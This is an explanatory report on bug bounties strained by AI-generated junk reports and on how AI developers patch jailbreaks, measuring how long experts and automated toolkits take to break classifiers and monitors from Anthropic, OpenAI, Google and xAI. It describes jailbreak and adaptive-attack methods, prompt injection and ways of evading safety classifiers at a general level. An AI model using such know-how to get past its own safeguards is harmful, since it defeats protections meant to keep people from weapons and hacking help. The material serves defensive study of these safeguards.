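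Vendors can compete with the black market on more than price. Maillart and colleagues worry that slow and uncertain payment tempts researchers to sell there. They compare bounties to Apple's music shop, which won customers from piracy by being cheap and easy to use. In the finder's formula, a reputation for paying promptly and fairly raises q without raising the bounty.

### Unpaid work, easy flaws and silence

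Bounties pay for results, so researchers earn nothing for searches that find no flaws or for flaws that someone else reported first. Finifter and colleagues found that most people who received a reward from either browser programme had received only one, and that the income was usually less than a full-time salary. Most newcomers to Google's programme never found a valid flaw. Hack the Pentagon's rewards averaged about $54 per participant.

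Defenders of bounties reply that researchers know the odds. One mailing-list contributor, mz, who had recently raised his own company's rewards, wrote that nobody forces researchers to gamble with their time. That is a fair answer to the charge of coercion, but it doesn't help a vendor keep skilled researchers who have realized they can earn more elsewhere.

Vendors could share the risk by inviting only proven researchers, raising the reward with each valid report, or paying grants even when a search finds nothing. The security consultancy Trail of Bits, in *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), objects that this hardly differs from hiring a firm to audit the code, and that newcomers can't earn an invitation without a chance to build a reputation. Trail of Bits sells such audits, but its point about newcomers is a good one, because much of a bounty's value comes from people the vendor wouldn't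 have known to hire.

Critics also complain that bounties draw attention to shallow flaws, because ten easy reports can be safer income than one difficult one. Google's price increase shows that vendors can partly correct this. The share of flaws from the second-lowest tier of products fell by about half as the share from the most sensitive products rose. But the share from the lowest tier didn't fall, even though its rewards hadn't changed, so paying more for difficult flaws didn't stop the easy reports. Removing easy flaws is also useful, since less skilled attackers are likely to find them too.

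A more serious danger is that a company will pay for individual flaws instead of changing how it writes software. Finifter and colleagues found that Firefox had many more critical flaws than Chrome, although the two companies had spent almost the same amount on bounties. They attributed the difference to the browsers' architecture. Engineers can still learn from bounty reports which mistakes recur, but a bounty doesn't give them the time or authority to redesign the product.

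Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bounty programme, has criticised private programmes that use confidentiality terms to buy researchers' silence. A researcher who accepts such terms may be unable to publish even if the company rejects the report or never fixes the flaw. The company then escapes the publication deadline that coordinated disclosure relies on, and users don't learn of the danger. Companies can reasonably answer that they need some secrecy while they prepare a patch. That justifies a confidentiality period with an end date, but not permanent silence about a flaw the company has decided not to fix.

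### When reports cost almost nothing to write

All these arguments depend on the vendor being able to tell a good report from a bad one without too much work. AI has made that harder, because a language model can produce a detailed, confidently worded report of a flaw that doesn't exist, and the person who submits it may not understand it well enough to notice.

The best-documented case is curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the project's bug bounty, which had run since April 2019, would end on 31 January. The project had recently received seven reports in 16 hours, none of which identified a vulnerability.

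According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg first tried to keep the bounty. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough. He blamed people more than AI, with some reason. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a report that he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted submissions that had led to corrections.

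According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, more than 15% of submissions to curl used to be real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the rate fell below 5% while the number of reports doubled. At those rates, the developers would have checked twice as many reports as in 2024 and found at least a third fewer vulnerabilities. Each check also took longer because false reports had become harder to recognise.

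A bounty is worth running only if:

v × (V − B) > c

where v is the share of reports that are valid, V is the value of a valid report, B is the bounty and c is the average cost of checking a report. Suppose a valid report is worth $2,500, the bounty is $500 and each check costs $200. With 15% of reports valid, each submission brings in $300 on average and the programme gains $100. At 5%, it brings in $100 and the programme loses $100. The break-even share is 10%.

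If an AI-written report takes a dollar's worth of effort and has a 2% chance of earning $500, the sender's expected profit is $9. Sending it makes sense for them even though someone else must do $200 of work to check it. Cheaper AI will make this worse unless checking gets cheaper too.

Google had a similar problem with its bounty for open-source software such as the programming language Go. From 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities there, saying that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the vast majority were invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google promised an update in early 2027 and kept its other programmes open.

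Not every closure can be attributed to invalid reports. Intel suspended its paid programme in September 2026 and replaced it with one that accepts reports but doesn't pay for them. The company gave no reason, and Phoronix's *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program* only speculated that AI was involved. HackerOne's figures also suggest that many reports are useful. According to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*, the company counted 46,947 submissions in March 2026, up 76% in a year. Roughly a quarter of them, or nearly 12,000, were valid.

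Valid reports can overwhelm a programme too. The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund to reward work on shared open-source code, stopped taking submissions in March 2026, having paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012. HackerOne, which runs it, said AI-assisted research was uncovering more flaws and had changed the balance between finding and fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The pause also ended the bounty for Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript on servers, which had relied on the fund since 2016, according to the project's *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

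A shortage of people to write patches lowers V in the formula, because a correct report is worth little to users while it waits for a patch. More rediscovery would also mean more duplicate reports, which have almost no value but still take time to check.

Ending payments removes the reason to gamble on a bad report but also discourages people who need the income. A small deposit, refunded if the report is valid, would target bad reports more precisely. In the example above, a deposit of more than about $9 would make the 2% gamble unprofitable. However, a deposit would also put off beginners who aren't sure they are right and people who can't easily send money abroad. Requiring a demonstration that the vendor can run automatically would lower c without charging anyone, though some real flaws are hard to demonstrate that way.

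Programmes can also pay for repairs. The Internet Bug Bounty had spent 80% of its payouts on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them. Google now directs open-source researchers to its Patch Rewards programme, which pays up to $15,000 for security improvements, according to Інше ТВ. In March, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies pledged $12.5 million for open-source security (ITPro, *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions*, 2026). A patch reduces maintainers' work only if they can check it faster than they could write their own, and AI can produce bad patches as easily as bad reports.

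## How is a language model safeguard patched, and why do jailbreaks come back?

A language model learns from examples what to refuse, so developers mostly fix a jailbreak by retraining the model or a classifier. This can stop nearly every copy of the reported attack within days or weeks, but a slightly changed version may still work.

### One repair, step by step

Suppose an outside tester sends an AI company a jailbreak that gets its model to help with cyberattacks. The company first tries to reproduce it. A model's answers vary between attempts, so engineers run the prompt many times to measure how often it works. They also need to know what range of requests it works on. OpenAI, for example, first checks whether a suspected universal jailbreak produces forbidden answers on several test examples, then tries it on longer hacking tasks.

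The longer tasks also show whether the jailbreak makes the model less capable. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found for GPT-5.6 Sol and ran it with blocking switched off. The model's success rate was 83.0%, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so an attacker who got past the safeguards would have kept nearly all of the model's ability.

Next, the company's engineers have another language model write hundreds of variants of the attack, with different wording and different harmful requests, because a classifier trained only on the reported prompt may learn to recognise just its exact wording. They also add harmless requests to the training data, ideally including some that resemble the attacks, so that the classifier has to learn to tell them apart.

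The company then decides what to retrain. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its refusal training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, while a separate classifier is easier to update (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025, *JailbreaksOverTime*). The classifier is usually the better choice for an urgent repair.

Sometimes the company also rewrites the rules behind the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a revision for Claude Fable 5, which the company had released in June. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote its rules about which biology requests to block, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and "dual-use" ones, which could serve either medicine or weapons.

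That update was meant to block less, and Anthropic says it cut the number of biology requests that the system diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Developers can follow the same steps after a jailbreak, using new data to train the classifier to block more.

Before deploying the new version, engineers run it on ordinary traffic and count the false positives. If there are too many, they add harmless examples or make the classifier less strict. After deployment, they test it against the original attack, its variants and older jailbreaks. When OpenAI retested its universal jailbreak with the safeguards switched on, the success rate had fallen from 10.0% to 0%. This is good evidence that the repair stopped that attack, but little evidence that it will stop the next one.

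### Moving a boundary

Suppose a program sets aside memory for 256 characters and copies in whatever the user types. An attacker can type 300 characters and overwrite the neighbouring memory. A programmer can fix this by adding a line that rejects anything longer than 256 characters. Other engineers can confirm by reading the line that it covers every possible input. This removes one instance of the mistake, but the same mistake may remain elsewhere in the program, as Stone found with variants of patched zero-days.

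A classifier gives each request x a score s(x), say between 0 and 1, and blocks the request if the score is at least a threshold t. It calculates the score using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so it has no equivalent line of code to correct. Training changes those numbers until known attacks score high and harmless examples score low. Nobody specifies what score a request outside the training data should get.

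The requests that score exactly t form a boundary between what the classifier allows and what it blocks. Retraining moves this boundary so that the classifier blocks the reported attack and usually nearby attacks too. But attackers can ask for the same thing in a vast number of ways, and the classifier will still allow some of them.

Retraining also changes the classifier's scores on inputs unlike the reported attack. It may start to block harmless requests it used to allow, or miss old attacks it used to catch, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Engineers therefore need to retest old jailbreaks as well as the new one.

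Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that after one such repair, a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. A 99% block rate would stop most people who copy a jailbreak. But if an attacker tried 100 different versions, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

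If the company banned each account after ten blocked attempts, the chance of success would be only 9.6% per account. Account bans can therefore make an imperfect classifier much more useful. But real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than 9.6%, and one whose attempts all share the same weakness will do worse.

Anthropic acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Its proposed severity scale for jailbreaks allows a higher rating if an attack exploits a fundamental capability of the model and no fix is likely soon. Ordinary users may depend on the same capability, so the developer can't simply remove it through training.

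### The safety margin

A developer can allow for the classifier's mistakes by blocking some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. A request then has to look clearly safe to get through, so making a dangerous request look slightly safer is often not enough. Anthropic can adjust the margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

In cybersecurity, the margin includes many tasks that help defenders more than attackers, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic initially blocked almost every biology request, which let it release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise classifier.

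The following numbers are invented to show the trade-off. A service receives 1,000,000 harmless requests and 100 attacks a day, each from a different user, and its engineers can choose between three thresholds:

| Block requests that score at least | Attacks blocked | Attacks that get through | Harmless users blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 95 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 1 | 50,000 |

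Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 15 more attacks but blocks 9,000 more harmless users, or 600 for each attack stopped. Lowering it further to 0.5 stops only four more attacks and blocks another 40,000 harmless users, or 10,000 for each attack stopped. At the strictest setting, about one in 500 blocked requests is an attack, so the company would be wrong to treat every blocked user as a suspect.

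Suppose a jailbreak lowers the score of any request by 0.2. A request to plan a complete cyberattack drops from 0.95 to 0.75, so it gets past a threshold of 0.9, but the stricter classifiers still block it. A request to find a common type of flaw drops from 0.6 to 0.4 and gets past even the strictest threshold. At that threshold, the jailbreak works only on the less dangerous request.

Anthropic describes many real jailbreaks as minor in this sense, because they get into the margin without reaching the behaviour the company most wants to block. But the margin doesn't help if a jailbreak lowers scores far enough. A drop of 0.5 would get the cyberattack request past all three thresholds.

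Lowering the threshold is also a quick emergency patch because it requires no new training, but it immediately blocks more harmless requests across all users. This does less harm if blocked users can get an answer from another model. Anthropic automatically sends requests that Fable 5's classifiers block to a less capable model, and OpenAI lets users retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

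OpenAI says the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its previous models. Potentially harmful activity can include a lot of legitimate security work, so the new safeguards don't necessarily stop ten times as many attacks.

### Learning from one example

The strongest published evidence for quick repairs comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). *Rapid Response* notes that people had publicly broken even the best new defences within hours of their release. It proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block whole classes of them after seeing a handful of examples.

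To test this, the researchers built a benchmark from six published attack strategies. The targets were OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller models, from Meta and Mistral, each with a classifier that checked incoming requests. The researchers assumed that a developer could recognise a harmful answer only after it had reached the user.

The defender saw a few successful attacks from each strategy and used them to update its safeguards. The researchers then ran one test with new harmful requests made using the same strategies, and another with modified strategies the defender had never seen. Training and testing used separate sets of 100 harmful requests, so the defender couldn't do well just by memorising requests.

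The central technique was jailbreak proliferation, which turns one observed attack into many. A language model summarised the strategy behind the observed attack, then wrote attacks in the same style for other harmful requests. It made 1,000 attempts per strategy, some of which were poor imitations of the original.

The researchers compared five ways of using the generated attacks:

- A language model wrote text filters that blocked matching requests.
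- The researchers retrained the existing classifier.
- They trained a much simpler classifier on numerical summaries of each request.
- They showed the existing classifier the five most similar known attacks each time it checked a request.
- A language model wrote a reminder about safety that the system added to users' requests.

Retraining the existing classifier worked best. Retraining on just one example of each strategy cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% for those strategies and 93.6% for unseen variants. The variants kept 6.4% of their original success rate, 16 times the 0.4% that remained for the familiar strategies. The text filters also worked well against familiar strategies, but their effectiveness fell much more against variants than the classifier's did.

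The number of generated attacks mattered more than the model that wrote them. Without any, attacks on the retrained classifier succeeded 12% of the time across both tests. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Replacing the weakest attack-writing model with the strongest reduced the success rate by about 40%.

All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests, but retraining the classifier increased them only slightly. The researchers had set its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. They measured refusals of harmless requests on real ChatGPT conversations from a collection already filtered to remove inappropriate content. That collection probably contains few borderline questions from security professionals or biologists, who are most likely to trigger false positives. Training on requests from the same collection may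 also have made the measured increase smaller than it would be on other conversations.

Peng and colleagues said their results would not apply to every kind of misuse. A developer has to discover a jailbreak before it can respond, which is easier if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of criminals. The developer also has to deploy the repair quickly, and even a fast repair comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. The approach is more promising when an attacker needs a long series of answers, or tries a jailbreak on minor requests before using it for something dangerous.

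Researchers also prepared the benchmark's variants in advance, whereas real attackers could study the updated classifier and design their next attack around it. The paper acknowledges that attackers who understood the method might find ways to exploit it.

### Retraining every week

Piet and colleagues examined how well a detector catches jailbreaks as they change over months. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, relying partly on a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% nine months later.

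Retraining the detector every week largely solved this problem. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the share of missed jailbreaks fell from 4% to 0.3%. After the first month, people no longer had to label examples. The researchers retrained the detector using its own classifications of new requests as labels, and this worked as well as having people label everything.

It worked because popular jailbreaks changed gradually. A detector that recognises this week's version can usually recognise next week's and learn from it. But if the detector labels an entirely new attack harmless, the next round of training reinforces the mistake.

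Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system to look for new attacks. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request that came with it, combines the jailbreak with known harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, even with a higher false positive rate of 1%, but caught some that the weekly detector missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts.

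Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, also tried to make a classifier notice unfamiliar attacks, working with Transurban, a toll-road company that had built a customer service chatbot. In a preliminary test, a widely used Meta classifier blocked 72% of plainly worded dangerous requests, but only 12% to 50% after the researchers disguised them in three known ways. Their own system flags requests that seem to differ from its training data and uses them to update itself. It reached its best block rate against a new type of attack after a median of two updates, though the slowest case took 38.

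These results are encouraging for defence against people who copy and share known jailbreaks, but they provide much less evidence about defence against skilled attackers. Yang and colleagues tested fixed attack methods, and Piet and colleagues explicitly assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't adapt to it.

### When the attacker reacts

That assumption can make a weak defence look excellent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored their attacks to each defence and used far more computing power than the original tests had. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

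Some of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. One defence, trained on existing prompt injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks. Attacks adapted to it succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues concluded that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not generalise to attackers who adapt.

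Separate classifiers did no better. Three of the four tested let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. People were harder to stop than automated attacks. In a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in an online contest collectively broke every defence.

These percentages don't predict how often an ordinary criminal would get past a commercial chatbot. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all, so they didn't try to limit the resources an attack used. They gave their automated attacks on classifiers the confidence score for each attempt, which a company would normally keep secret. They also mostly tested one defence at a time, while a real service might also ban the attacker's account after a few attempts. The study is strong evidence that the original tests were too easy, but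 weaker evidence about how safe a complete system is.

The later study also doesn't directly refute Peng and colleagues, because it tested changing attacks against a fixed defence, while *Rapid Response* tested a changing defence against a fixed set of attacks. Both sides change in the patch-and-rediscover cycle, so a good test of it would let the attackers try again after every repair and measure how much longer each new jailbreak took to find.

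OpenAI came closer to this before launching GPT-5.6, when it held several rounds of testing with the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI reported jailbreaks, and OpenAI tried to block them before the next round. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Developers can also search for new attacks while they repair a safeguard. In earlier work on image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when researchers searched for new attacks on the system as it learned, and it protected only against the kinds of attack they searched for. For a chatbot, developers would attack each retrained classifier, add the successful attacks to the training data and train it again. OpenAI says it runs automated red-teaming continuously after release, which could supply such attacks.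 Outsiders can't tell how much each round improves the safeguards.

### Quick fixes and long-term work

Companies disagree about whether individual jailbreak reports are worth collecting, partly because they disagree about how much a fix achieves. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.

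Google reportedly doesn't consider disclosure programmes the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

The 93.6% reduction in *Rapid Response* supports their reply if a class means one strategy and modest changes to it, but less well if a class includes anything an attacker might try after studying the repair. Attackers can also combine simple public techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves cite research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks this way in two of four leading models. Twenty techniques make 190 pairs, and a classifier that has learned to block each technique on its own may still miss some of the pairs.

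Google's position is convincing as a description of the underlying problem, but it is a poor reason not to collect reports. No retrained classifier has removed the general weakness to jailbreaks, and a lasting solution may require a different way of building models. Blocking a known jailbreak still protects people in the meantime, and a collection of real attacks would help with the long-term research. Software companies fix individual memory errors even though they know a safer programming language would prevent most of them.

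The two sides would probably agree about many individual repairs if they said what they expected each one to do. A few examples can be enough to stop a jailbreak that is circulating now, but there is much less evidence that they make the next jailbreak harder to find, which would be the AI equivalent of depletion in software.

### Copies that nobody can patch

This procedure depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and then use it without the developer's involvement.

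OpenAI can replace the classifiers on its own service overnight, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. Refusal training is part of the model, but that person can weaken it by retraining the model. The developer of a downloaded model also doesn't see users' requests, so it can't discover new jailbreaks by monitoring use, and it has no accounts to ban.

Publishing a safer version of an open-weight model doesn't change the copies people already have, and a jailbreak that works on an old copy will keep working on it. Old copies are a problem with ordinary software too, but most people who run an outdated browser are potential victims of an attack and would benefit from the patch. Someone who uses an open-weight model to plan a crime benefits from keeping the old version.

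Companies that offer open-weight models as an online service can add classifiers and update them. This protects against misuse through that service, but anyone the classifiers block can download the model instead if they have the equipment to run it. Jailbreaks also sometimes transfer from one model to another, so attackers can practise unseen on a downloaded model before trying a method on a monitored service.

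The developer of an open-weight model has to do most of its safety work before release. It can leave some dangerous material out of the training data, test the model assuming attackers will remove every safeguard, or decide not to publish the parameters. If it finds a serious problem later, it can warn people and make its next model safer, but it can't repair the one it has released.

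## Are safeguards getting harder to break?

Since 2023 the best safeguards have become much harder for most people to break, but expert testers still break them. The size of the improvement is difficult to estimate because the tests used different attackers, levels of access and definitions of success.

### Jailbreaks that anyone could copy

In 2023 an attacker could often just copy a jailbreak someone else had posted. *Do Anything Now* (2023), named after the best-known example, studies the jailbreaks people were sharing then.

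Copied or simple attacks still worked well a year later. In May 2024 UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested attacks on four leading models, which it did not name. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, the models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when the researchers tried each attack five times. Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* gives the range as 98% to 100%, and says every model answered at least a few harmful questions without any jailbreak.

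If the researchers counted a case as a success when any of five tries worked, and the tries were independent, an attack with a 37% chance per try would succeed in 90% of cases. This is still a reasonable way to test a chatbot that doesn't ban anyone, because an attacker can also try five times.

By August 2025 developers were testing far more before release, but outsiders still announced jailbreaks almost immediately. *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* reports that OpenAI told SC Media testers had spent about 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5. At least three groups claimed to have jailbroken the model within a day of its release. Two of them said they had obtained instructions for making a Molotov cocktail after three or four messages.

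These claims came from security companies describing their own successes, and a petrol bomb is much simpler than the biological weapons that developers worry about most. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) explains why such claims can be true even when a developer's own tests look reassuring. Davies's team at UK AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests, because the developer had concentrated its defences on a narrow set of dangers.

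### Anthropic's paid challenges

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack those narrower defences. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The company invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a model protected by an early version. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

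The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the best attempt got answers to six.

One report did seem to succeed at first, because a mistake in the test system let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Engineers can fix such a mistake like any other software bug, but attackers can exploit flaws in the surrounding software as well as in the classifier.

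The early version also refused many harmless requests, so its success didn't show that a practical service could resist attacks as well. Anthropic then built a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more of its real traffic than the model alone, and used 23.7% more computing power. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks was the early version.

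*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further challenges against four systems, all meant to be usable in practice. This time there were eight questions, and the researchers called a jailbreak high-risk if it answered at least six of them with half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of which answered all eight | High-risk jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost, relative to the first system |
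|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 1.9 | 100% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 150% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 27.8% |
| A check of the model's internal activity that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5% |

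The last system has the lowest rate, but one jailbreak is too few for a reliable comparison. If it were as easy to break as the first system, we would expect 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. If it were as easy to break as the second or third, that chance would be nearly 50%. The challenges also differed in their questions, their payments and the Claude models being protected.

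The savings are clearer. The last system costs about a fortieth as much to run as the second, and there is no sign that it is easier to break. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of requests. It matters that Anthropic kept this rate low, because a developer can make almost any safeguard harder to break by blocking more harmless requests.

Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking the last system without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. By the rule of three, people like them would need at least 580 hours on average to find one, if each hour gives the same chance of success. This estimate may be a poor guide to other attackers. Nobody in the third system's challenge answered all eight questions in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the challenge found universal jailbreaks for that system. They needed substantial effort and automated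 tools.

Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4 with a difficult multiple-choice science test. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other, while guessing would give about 25%. An attacker who can't tell good scientific advice from bad would struggle to use a model that makes so many mistakes. Developers can't rely on this effect, however, because OpenAI's best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol barely reduced the model's hacking ability.

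### Ten minutes and seven hours

The most widely quoted evidence of progress comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI's testers compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

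This comparison covers only two models, so it can't establish a trend. The tests also measured somewhat different things, since the expert only had to find and apply a public jailbreak for the first model but had to invent a new one for the second. Much of the increase could therefore come from blocking publicly known attacks. That would still protect against people who copy jailbreaks, who probably far outnumber those who can invent them.

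A different pair of models could have given a much less impressive result. Davies says his team needed about 30 minutes to break one provider's latest model and five hours to break another's. Open-weight models remained much easier to break. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

Safeguards don't seem to improve automatically as models become more capable. UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition in which people attacked many models. Scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the differences in how well the models resisted the attacks. AISI attributes improvements in safeguards mostly to the money and effort that some companies have put into them. A company that invests less can therefore release a very capable model with weak safeguards.

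Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". His team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defences improved, so a safeguard that took seven hours to break in 2025 might have taken the same people much longer in 2023. If attackers and safeguards improve at the same rate, expert time stays constant even though a beginner finds each new model harder to break.

But an expert who spends seven hours finding a jailbreak may then explain it to someone else in ten minutes, so discovery time is a poor measure of how long the next person will need. Developers need to know both how long discovery takes and how quickly they can block a jailbreak once it starts to spread.

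### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In 2026 OpenAI published results for two successive models that UK AISI had tested before release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that took six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got forbidden answers to every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long, multi-step tasks.

OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. UK AISI couldn't check whether the final version worked, including against the jailbreak it had found, because the copy it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the version it launched blocked every severe hacking jailbreak that other outside testers had found and verified.

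The biology tests of GPT-5.5 show why developers use several safeguards. Experts who kept trying could get past the model's refusal training, but a separate classifier identified the most serious jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that the complete system blocked every severe jailbreak that testers had verified.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6, which followed in July, in three ways. It first ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. OpenAI scored each jailbreak by counting the hacking tasks an attacker could complete with it while getting past every safeguard, sometimes over hundreds of steps.

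The safeguards stopped about 88% of what the best jailbreak could do with blocking switched off, even before repairs cut its success rate from 10.0% to 0%. OpenAI didn't report how well an equally large search for jailbreaks would do against the repaired system.

Four private organisations also attacked the model for more than a month, starting on 3 June. They could read the reasoning of the monitor that decides whether to block an answer and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Many of these testers had worked on earlier OpenAI models, so they already knew a lot about how the safeguards worked. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch.

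UK AISI had similar access and could also read the exact wording of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI repaired its safeguards between rounds of testing, but UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

Inside access makes an attacker faster. Someone who can read the monitor's reasoning learns why each attempt failed, while an ordinary user may learn only that the system blocked it. A criminal also risks losing the account. The hours UK AISI needed therefore probably underestimate the time an equally skilled outsider would need, but measuring the difference would require testing both kinds of attacker.

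The access also makes it hard to compare the two models. The reported times are similar, at six hours for GPT-5.5 and "often within hours" for GPT-5.6. But OpenAI didn't describe UK AISI's access to GPT-5.5 in the same detail, and if testers could see more of the GPT-5.6 safeguards, those safeguards could have improved even though the times are similar. OpenAI had given UK AISI some of this access before. In earlier tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI had let UK AISI read its internal rules and the monitor's reasoning, and had switched off some protections so that testers could attack others separately.

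The time taken to find a jailbreak in each round would be more informative. If repairs were using up the jailbreaks that UK AISI could find, its experts should have needed longer in each successive round. OpenAI reported only that they often succeeded within hours, which is consistent with a rise from two hours to 20 or with no change.

### What a jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI tried to compare different companies' safeguards by estimating how much money an attacker would need to break them. In late July, it announced results for four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic parts and built a toolkit that automatically combined the parts in new ways. They sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about hacking.

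FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas. For each model, it calculated how much someone using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

Finding a universal jailbreak, one that worked in every area, cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one for hacking alone cost $24 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times as much as for Grok 4.5.

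Because FAR.AI attacked all four models in the same way, the gap between them is good evidence that some companies' safeguards are much weaker than others'. Some of the successful jailbreaks used parts that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI has worked with developers, and Cunningham and colleagues thank it for testing versions of Anthropic's classifiers, but the gap is too large to dismiss because of these ties.

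FAR.AI couldn't break GPT-5.6 Sol, although UK AISI had broken it in every round. FAR.AI's toolkit recombined known methods, while UK AISI's experts could invent new ones and had inside information about the safeguards. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's work would cost $1,200, so the $14,000 estimate isn't a minimum price for every attacker. FAR.AI also found that skilled people could increase the number of universal jailbreaks for some models about tenfold.

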